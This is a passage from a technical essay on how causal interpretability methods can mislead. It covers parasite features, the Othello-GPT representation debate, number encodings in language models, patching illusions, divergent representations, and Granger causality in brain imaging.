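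However, small networks sometimes use non-linear codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along one line, and no rotation can give them separate blocks. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss variables that these networks use.

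Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a grammar rule that no competent model of English follows: "the man next to the counter" takes "is", but "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

Suppose a layer has a direction g whose value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. Another direction, n, makes the verb plural when its value is positive and singular when it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. The layer can be recoded as p = g and q = n − g, which is linear and invertible.

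- The "man" sentence has p = −1 and q = 0. Copying p = 1 from the "woman" sentence gives n = q + p = 1, and the verb becomes "are".
- The "woman" sentence has p = 1 and q = −2. Copying p = −1 from the "man" sentence gives n = −3, and the verb stays "is".

Both swaps agree with the absurd rule. As with u and v in the first example of recoding, changing p while holding q fixed also changes n. Sutter and colleagues call p a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

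They prove that linear maps can create such features under fairly weak conditions. The map has to turn a difference along the first direction into a movement k times as large along the second. The factor k must be large enough that every swap between the two groups crosses the threshold for changing the output, but small enough that no swap within a group does. A suitable k exists if the groups are compact and far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, the same result holds for rotations.

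In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used rotations followed by an arbitrary invertible linear change to just two coordinates. This slightly more flexible map was enough to impose the absurd rule on Pythia-1B. They also used it to find a more believable variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The variable, proposed in an established benchmark, records whether the units digits produce a carry. They do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable.

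To see how the map succeeded, the researchers moved the state to points throughout the two-dimensional plane it had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which is a genuine feature, the two directions lined up. Removing the whole plane lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Llama's addition therefore hardly depends on this plane, though other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what is removed.

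### Penalising complexity and limiting the map's own work

If linear maps are too restrictive for some networks and too permissive for others, a researcher might allow all maps but penalise complicated ones. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful enough probe can compute a property instead of finding it in the network. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, comparing its accuracy with its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* treats that debate as unresolved.

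The Pythia results show why a penalty is attractive. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly with the model's own performance, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect before the model had learned anything. The researchers say they therefore lean towards the linear explanation but can't formally justify the preference. But a penalty would also count against the recurrent networks' code, which is real but non-linear. And it would have to be very strict to exclude the parasite features, which needed only a change to two coordinates after a rotation.

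Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. Any accuracy the map reaches there can't be due to anything the network has learned, so it measures how much the map computes by itself. This check shows that the eight-layer map is too powerful to be informative, but not whether the trained network uses the proposed algorithm. It would also probably miss many parasite features, because they combine directions that a network learns in training, such as gender and the number of a verb.

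A limit on how far the map can stretch the activations would block some parasite features. Sun and Toneva use such a limit in their definition of a representation, where the linear maps between hidden states and outputs can't make any vector longer. In the parasite construction, a limit on stretching would cap k, but the k needed is smaller when the two groups of inputs are further apart. If the unused gender direction already has large values, the map needs to stretch very little, so whether the limit works depends on the scale of the activations.

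Researchers can also test the coordinates that the high-level model leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 ways of scoring explanations on ten simulated systems. The researchers knew the correct explanation of each system and created incorrect ones by altering either the system or the explanation. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones, and only if the interventions also included the supposedly irrelevant variables. The researchers' own score passed every test, and its value could stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

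The map for each system was written by hand, so these results don't show how well the score would work on a map trained to pass it. The theorem's construction can pass at least one version of the test. Suppose both equalities in the equality task have their own coordinates and all the other coordinates should be irrelevant. Copying the others from run s into run b gives the same code as copying both equality coordinates from b into s. The proof guarantees that the network gives the algorithm's answer for that code, which depends only on the equalities in b. The answer to b therefore doesn't change, so the other coordinates appear irrelevant.

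### Control and success on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard partly welcome the theorem because its proof gives a recipe for changing a network's answers through concepts that people understand, one concept at a time. On Woodward's account of causal explanation, a good explanation provides this kind of control. If the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, however complicated the map. They accept that some maps may be too complicated for anyone to use.

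I think this is too large a concession. In the example with coloured shapes, the experimenter can reverse the answer by "changing V", but only because the map looks up a hidden state that produces the other answer. Anyone who knew which hidden states produce each answer could do the same without mentioning V. The experimenter does control the answer, but this doesn't explain how the network names shapes when nobody intervenes.

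Their other reply is more convincing. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with inputs they haven't tested. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do, and we explain this by the matching algorithm. We should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, if they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or applied only to faces. An artificial map gives no reason to expect a new kind of input to produce the right value of the intermediate variable.

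*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a test of this kind. In the main language experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with completely different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and rotations still did reasonably well. The earlier success on random models therefore depended on familiar names.

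The result therefore depends heavily on how new the test inputs are. On an ordinary test set, the random models appeared to use the algorithm, and testing on new names revealed the mistake. Parasite features are harder to catch this way. Sutter and colleagues found that they also worked on held-out test data. A direction that separates "man" from "woman" may well separate "king" from "queen" too, in which case the false rule would also work for new words.

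A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it can predict when the network will succeed. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, the models succeeded when they applied an algorithm they already had to the new input.

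This supports using causal variables to make predictions, and it gives researchers a test that doesn't depend on the outputs of edited runs. But the study used only linear maps, so it doesn't show whether non-linear maps that pass the same interchange tests would predict the models' behaviour less well.

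## Mistaken causal claims about artificial networks

Whether a network's code is linear can depend on which variable a researcher looks for. In 2022, one team concluded that a network trained on the board game Othello stored the board in a non-linear code. A year later, another team labelled the pieces differently and found a linear code in the same network.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After the model had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

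They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error of about 27% when they were trained on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe's output was a different board. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted for the new board and the legal moves it missed. These errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the network uses a representation of the board, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

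Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes of colour. Editing the network's representation of the board also became simpler, because it only required adding a vector for the new label at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as gradient descent. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent.

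Let c be 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and 0 when White is. Let o be 1 when the disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, and 0 otherwise. The two codings are then related by o = c XOR t.

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | o = c⊕t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 0 (mover's) |
| White | Black | 0 | 1 | 1 (opponent's) |
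| Black | White | 1 | 0 | 1 (opponent's) |
| White | White | 0 | 0 | 0 (mover's) |

Suppose the network has one direction for o and another for t. If we plot the four cases with o on one axis and t on the other, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square, and so are the two white ones. No straight line separates black from white, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these directions. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute c = o⊕t itself.

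In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggested that the earlier non-linear probe had done this, but called the idea speculation. Some evidence supports it. Nanda trained a linear probe of colour only on odd-numbered moves or only on even-numbered ones, so that the player to move was always the same, and the probe was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda reversed its answers.

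This is the same kind of recoding as the XOR example that broke the blocks, and it has the same effect on interventions. "Make this disc black" becomes "set o to 1 − t", which gives the disc to the mover when Black is to move and to the opponent when White is, and no single vector can do both. Changing whose turn it is also means different things in the two codings. Changing t switches every disc's owner if we keep the colours fixed, and every disc's colour if we keep the owners fixed.

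Few people have disputed the correction. Wattenberg was an author of both studies, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The first team was right that the network uses a representation of the board, and their edits worked. But when linear probes failed for one choice of labels, they wrongly inferred that the code was essentially non-linear. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear code, while Wattenberg had expected a non-linear one.

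Nanda and colleagues think that whether a network represents something linearly depends partly on which feature we take it to represent. For example, in Newton's law of gravity, the force depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A neuron that stored the squared distance would encode the square linearly but the distance non-linearly, and they see no neutral way to decide which is the natural feature.

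The board also doesn't fully explain how the network chooses moves. From the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network still uses the board at that stage.

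Finding the right linear code doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), researchers trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A one-layer version had a linear code for the board and chose legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing the code showed that the network didn't depend on it to choose moves. In a four-layer version, the edits worked about as well as in the full Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, all learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

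### Numbers as magnitudes, digits or circles

Researchers disagree more about how language models store numbers. A model could place numbers along a line in order of size, or it could store each digit separately.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argued in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that language models represent numbers along a line. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of them.

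They steered Mistral along the probe's weights while it answered four-digit addition questions, and counted the intervention as a success if the answer became larger. The best choice of layers gave a success rate of 73%. They concluded that the model uses the linearly encoded value. But raising a single digit also makes a number larger, so this test can't distinguish a linear encoding from a digit code.

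Digits better explain another of their experiments. They asked the model for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activations at one digit of 5678 with those at the same place in 9999. Each replacement changed the answer as if only that digit of 5678 had become a 9. Replacing the 5 gave 10912, which is 9678 + 1234, and replacing the 6 gave 7212, which is 5978 + 1234.

This happened even where a probe could read a larger number from the activations, such as 123 at the 3 in 1234. If the model used that value, replacing those activations with the ones from the same position in 9999 should have made it answer as if the number were 9994. Instead, it answered as if the number were 1294.

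*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from models' arithmetic errors. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, but a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer. If the model represented numbers by their magnitude, its wrong answers would more often be close to the correct one.

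They trained a separate probe for each digit, placing the values 0 to 9 around a circle. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers. Similar probes for most other number bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

Reversing the signs of both coordinates of a point on the circle moves it halfway round, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva made this edit in Llama while it completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =".

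| Edit | Exactly the intended number |
|---|---|
| Half-turn of the hundreds digit | 15% |
| Half-turn of the tens digit | 10% |
| Half-turn of the units digit | 15% |
| Move along a magnitude line to a chosen number | under 1% |
| Random replacement | 0.1% |

About half the digit edits came close to the intended number, so the digit code did much better than the line on the same strict test. But the edits still failed to produce the exact number at least 85% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may have other codes for numbers, or some information may have moved elsewhere before their edit.

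Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with circles. They represented a number a from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 37, for instance, is seven-tenths of the way round the circle that repeats every 10, and 37 hundredths of the way round the one that repeats every 100. They called this shape a generalised helix and fitted it to the activations with the formula

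h = C·(a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)),

where C is a matrix that turns these nine numbers into an activation vector.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the helix's approximation of the activations for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They did the same with the real activations and with three other approximations. The table gives the largest rise in any layer for three of their six tasks.

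| What they inserted | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the circles account for most of the helix's success, and a smooth function of magnitude performs badly. For division and multiplication, the helix performs hardly better than the polynomial and worse than the activations' main directions of variation, which can be found without assuming anything about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition but may use additional structure for other tasks.

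The half-turn edits of Levy and Geva can't distinguish separate digits from a helix. A half-turn of a circle for the tens digit changes 375 to 325, and so does a half-turn of the circle that repeats every 100, which adds 50 and drops the carry. The two codes differ in which numbers are neighbours. On the tens-digit circle, 39 is at the same point as 30, while on the circle that repeats every 100 it is next to 40.

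*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like number codes throughout six language models, which supports the circles. But a repeating pattern isn't enough to show that a model can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM had the stronger pattern repeating every 10, yet numbers with different last digits were far harder to separate in its activations. The strength of the pattern depends on the average activations for each last digit, and the variation among numbers with the same last digit can be large enough to obscure the differences between those averages.

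Whether models use magnitude to calculate is also still disputed. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in the distances between models' representations of pairs of numbers, while digit count accounted for 8–15%. These figures describe how the activations are arranged, so they don't establish which part of that arrangement the models use to calculate.

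The role of circular patterns may also differ between models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that carry the answer to an arithmetic question. The 11 directions that best matched circular patterns had 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. A researcher who assumed that Gemma's code was circular would therefore miss most of it.

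### The same number in different coordinates

Juan and colleagues also found two ways to underestimate what a number code does. They asked whether Gemma stores the answer to a sum in the same directions when it reads the sum as text and as an image. They learned separate directions for each format, then tested each set on the other format. On their scale, 0% is the effect of swapping random directions and 100% is the effect of swapping the format's own directions.

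For the same operation, reusing the directions unchanged gave only 53.2% of the effect. From that result alone, someone might conclude that the model has largely separate number codes for text and images. But when the researchers rotated the change produced by a swap in one format to fit the other, the effect rose to 71.8%. Also multiplying the rotated change by a single number raised the effect to 91.4%, close to the 96.3% from an unrestricted linear map. A random rotation failed. The fitted multiplier from text to images was about 0.65, so the same change of number is a smaller movement in the image code.

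Their other result is about when an effect appears. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, and nine of the 22 dimensions help select the next digit. The other 13 still carry the number, but changing them barely affects that digit, so they seem to have no effect if you measure only the next output.

Those 13 dimensions do affect the model's later output. The researchers took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the part of the state in those dimensions. The model still wrote the 5, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other number. The researchers found the same pattern in another model, Ministral 3 14B. An experimenter who claims that a variable has no effect therefore needs to specify which later outputs they checked.

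### The subspace patching illusion

A search for directions can also find an effect in a part of a network that normally contributes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen with two directions, one causally disconnected and one dormant. The causally disconnected direction distinguishes the inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on the inputs in question.

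Let a be the disconnected coordinate and b the dormant one, with the output y = b. The base input gives the state (−1, 0) and the source gives (1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The base has the coordinate −1/√2 along v, and the source has 1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so the experimenter adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the base.
3. The state becomes (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

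Because b is the same for both inputs, the size of this change comes entirely from a, which has no effect on the output. But the change is made along v, which includes b, so patching switches b on. If the source input should give a higher output under the high-level model, the experiment seems to confirm that v carries the relevant variable.

| What the experimenter copies from the source | New state (a, b) | y |
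|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The coordinate along (−1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

A simple check is to copy the whole state, as in the fourth row. This has no effect, so the part can't be how this component passes on the difference between the two inputs. Another check is to test the direction that the experimenter left out as irrelevant, as in the last row. It has an equally large effect with the opposite sign, and the two effects cancel on ordinary inputs.

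Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a language model that completes the "John and Mary" sentences. They searched the hidden units of an MLP layer, a component that expands a vector into a larger set of units and then compresses it again. The compression removes many directions in the larger set, which leaves them disconnected from the layer's output. The search found one direction that seemed to carry the position of a name, although an earlier analysis of the model's circuit had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

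They also used the search to find a direction that does carry this information, and confirmed its role by examining the mechanism as well as the final output. They think patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

The same problem may explain why earlier work could edit a model's facts even in layers that don't seem to store them. Researchers can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with another city with a small change to the weights of one layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. The edit may therefore create a new route to the answer instead of changing a stored fact.

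Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute this account. They make two main objections:

- The definition of an illusion is too broad. Even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the method for detecting illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept.
- The illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice are artefacts of how they trained and evaluated their directions.

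Wu and colleagues nevertheless credit the examples and discussion with advancing the field.

Recoding the toy example shows how the definition might be too broad. Let p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (b − a)/√2, so that y = (p + q)/√2. Suppose p and q are the activations of two real units, one raising the output and the other lowering it by the same amount. It would be reasonable to say that the first unit promotes an answer and the second suppresses it, and to test this by patching the first unit alone. But p is the direction v, which the definition counts as illusory.

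Makelov and colleagues discuss this reading too. They accept that a component could contain two parts that carry a variable and cancel out. However, their results suggest that one could find such a pair in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, and they find it implausible that all these layers really work this way. The toy example partly supports both sides, because its algebra fits either a dormant direction or two active ones that cancel. Deciding between them requires evidence about how the network computes p and q.

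The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described in 2026 weaken the second objection as a general defence, because they combine two directions in much the same way and still worked on held-out data. But they came from maps slightly more flexible than the rotations Wu and colleagues defended.

### Edited states that the network never produces

In the toy example, the patched state (0, 1) never occurs without intervention, because b is 0 on both inputs. An interchange intervention copies values that some input produces, but it can combine them with the rest of the state in a way that no input does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

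They prove that repeated patching must eventually produce such states unless the natural ones have a special arrangement. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this.

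Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods in language models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into another. For all three methods, edited states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

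Divergence is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, suppose an output depends only on whether b is positive, and the natural states (a, b) are (1, 0.5) and (3, 2). Copying b from the first state into the second gives (3, 0.5), which is not a natural state, but the output is the same because b is still positive.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that takes four numbers and feeds three units:

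- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average state for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and an experimenter adds this vector to both B states to turn them into A.

| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
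|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, so the experiment appears to show how the network recognises A. But in case 1 the edit works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input.

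A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the example, a third class, C, becomes more likely as a separate context signal increases. Without the signal, the edited case 1 state gives A as intended. When the signal is 0.9, the same edit gives C, although no natural state would give C at that signal level. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which is impractical.

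Patching can mislead in a similar way when two active units cancel each other out. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4, and h1 always equals h2 on natural inputs. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h2 changes the base to (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. This matches the source's output, although h3 and h4 normally account for the difference between the two outputs. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks but could arise when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions.

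The proposed remedy adds a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each swap, the method averages natural states that have the values the edited state should have. The penalty rises when the edited state is far from this average or points in a different direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

They tested another version on a small artificial classifier, penalising only the coordinates that carry the variables and dropping the usual training on outputs. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across these tests, transfer tended to be better when divergence in training was lower.

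Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Pulling edited states towards an average can also create another state that the network never produces, unless the natural states being averaged are similar enough. In the three-unit example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

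Keeping every edit natural would also rule out some informative experiments. Geiger and colleagues point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that exact transformations can include interventions outside the normal range, while constructive abstraction restricts them to what happens on real inputs. In half of their tests, Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions still fitted the edited boards, averaging 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the edit. Those boards never occurred in training, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

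## Mistaken causal claims about brains

A researcher who studies an artificial network chooses how to recode its activations and can undo it. In brain research, the measuring instrument usually does the recoding. A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner records changes in the blood instead of the activity of neurons, and an electrode on the scalp picks up signals from many places at once. Neuroscientists often can't recover the original variables, and they can rarely set one of them to a chosen value.

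Neuroscientists base most claims about which brain region influences which on recordings alone, and fewer on stimulation, where the experimenter changes brain activity and observes what follows. Recordings can mislead because of how the instrument transforms the signals, and stimulation can mislead because it changes more than the experimenter intended.

### Prediction and intervention

Granger causality is one of the most popular ways to infer the direction of influence from recordings. Its simplest form, described in *Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2023), measures how much the past of a source recording improves a prediction of a target recording that already uses the target's own past.

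Granger causality measures prediction, not the effect of an intervention. Suppose a region that nobody records sends the same signal to region X after one second and to region Y after two. Y then repeats whatever X did a second earlier, so X's past predicts Y perfectly, but setting X to another value would have no effect on Y. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, point out that Granger's own definition guards against this because it compares a prediction from all the information in the universe with one from everything except the source's past. No brain recording contains anywhere near that much information.

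Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, define causes by outside manipulation. They quote a review that took a correlation between activity in two brain regions, the amygdala and the hippocampus, as support for the view that the amygdala improves memory by changing activity in the hippocampus. If amygdala activity also predicted memory, but added nothing once hippocampal activity was known, the data would fit the review's account, but they would also fit one in which the hippocampus drives both the amygdala and memory. The data would show only that the amygdala has no direct effect on memory, and whether an effect counts as direct depends on which other variables the researchers recorded.

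Recordings support firmer conclusions if the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, because any brain signal that varies with the stimulus must then be an effect of it. A signal that helps a decoder identify the stimulus may not be an effect. In the earlier example of decoder weights, one such sensor recorded only noise. A signal that varies with the stimulus but does not improve the decoder must be an indirect effect. Weichwald and colleagues applied these rules to scalp recordings from 18 men whom they had told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that rhythms in some higher areas responded to the instruction only through other brain processes.

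Even with no hidden causes, Granger causality can greatly understate an effect. Suppose two signals, x and y, change as follows at each step:

- next x = 0.5·x + y + noise with variance 1
- next y = 0.8·y + noise with variance 0.36

The variance of y is then 1, so raising y by one standard deviation raises the next x by 1. Squaring this response and dividing by the variance of the noise in x gives 1.

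When y is removed from the prediction, the best coefficient for x rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because x is correlated with y and can partly stand in for it. The variance of the prediction error rises from 1 to 1.6, so the Granger value, the relative increase, is 0.6. This is less than 1 by 0.4, the square of the correlation between x and y.

*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) proves that this relation always holds in two-variable models of this kind. The paper also fits a larger model to fMRI recordings of 80 brain regions in 10 people at rest. Granger values were on average 39.4% below the model's responses when the prediction already used the target region, and 73.0% below when it used all the other regions too. Nobody stimulated these brains, and the responses also come from the fitted model, so the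 comparison doesn't show that the responses are correct.

Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, consider a similar criticism mainly a dispute about words. The critics wanted a measure of the underlying mechanism, which Granger causality is not meant to provide. This reply seems fair, but it also means that a small Granger value is not evidence that stimulating the source would do little.

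### Blood flow and the direction of influence

Blood responds to neural activity over several seconds, and faster in some brain regions than in others. Suppose the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, becomes active 1.5 seconds after the cortex. If the blood response takes 8 seconds to peak in the cortex but only 4 in the striatum, the striatum's signal peaks 5.5 seconds after the cortex became active and the cortex's own signal peaks at 8 seconds, so the scan shows the two regions in the wrong order.

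David, Guillemain and colleagues found such a reversal in rats with an inherited form of epilepsy (*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, 2008). At rest, the rats have a seizure roughly once a minute, lasting about 20 seconds. Earlier electrode recordings had traced the seizures to a part of the cortex that processes touch around the mouth. David and colleagues scanned six rats and implanted electrodes in the cortex, thalamus and striatum of five others. They calculated Granger causality first from the raw fMRI signals, then from neural activity estimated with a model of the blood response.

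| Pair of regions | Raw fMRI | fMRI after correction for blood flow | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | striatum drives cortex | cortex drives striatum | cortex drives striatum |
| Cortex and thalamus | no clear direction | cortex drives thalamus | cortex drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | striatum drives thalamus | striatum drives thalamus | no clear direction |

Analysis of the raw signals pointed to the striatum as the source of the seizures, while analysis of the corrected signals and the electrode recordings pointed to the cortex. On average, the electrical spike in the cortex came 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum, though in one rat the thalamus came first. The cortex had the earliest neural response but by far the slowest blood response, with a half-width of 21 seconds, compared with 8.5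 in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus.

A second method, which fits a model of neural activity and blood flow together, also favoured the cortex as the driver for the group as a whole. But for two of the six rats, the single best model had the striatum as the driver, although the evidence was weak in one of them.

The electrode results also come from timing and statistical dependence, not from an intervention. David and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment in which other researchers silenced this part of the cortex with a drug and the seizures stopped. This shows that the seizures depend on the cortex, but not that they start there. Inhibiting part of the substantia nigra, another deep structure, also blocks seizures in these rats, and nobody thinks they start there.

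Differences in blood flow don't always lead to such mistakes. Suppose the blood signal is z(t) = y(t) + 0.5·y(t − 1), where y is the neural activity. Anyone who knows the past of z can work out the past of y, because y(t) = z(t) − 0.5·z(t − 1) + 0.25·z(t − 2) − …, with ever smaller terms. So if another region's past doesn't help predict y, it doesn't help predict z either.

This is the block condition from earlier, with each region's history as its own block. Recoding each history separately does no harm if one can undo the recoding using only present and past values. The filter z(t) = y(t) + 2·y(t − 1) fails this requirement because the coefficients of its inverse double in size with each step back in time. The past of z then no longer determines the past of y, and another region's signal may supply the missing information and so appear to influence y.

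Novelli and colleagues found that simplified versions of the standard models of the blood response can be undone in this way for a wide range of plausible parameter values, but not for values that make the signal dip briefly before it rises. Researchers still disagree about whether real blood signals dip like this. One widely used model can be undone only if a ratio of two signal strengths exceeds 1.27, but a popular software package sets this ratio to 1 by default.

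This guarantee covers only whether a Granger value is zero, because blood flow can still change the size of a nonzero value. David and colleagues compared the sizes of the values in the two directions, so the guarantee wouldn't have covered their conclusion.

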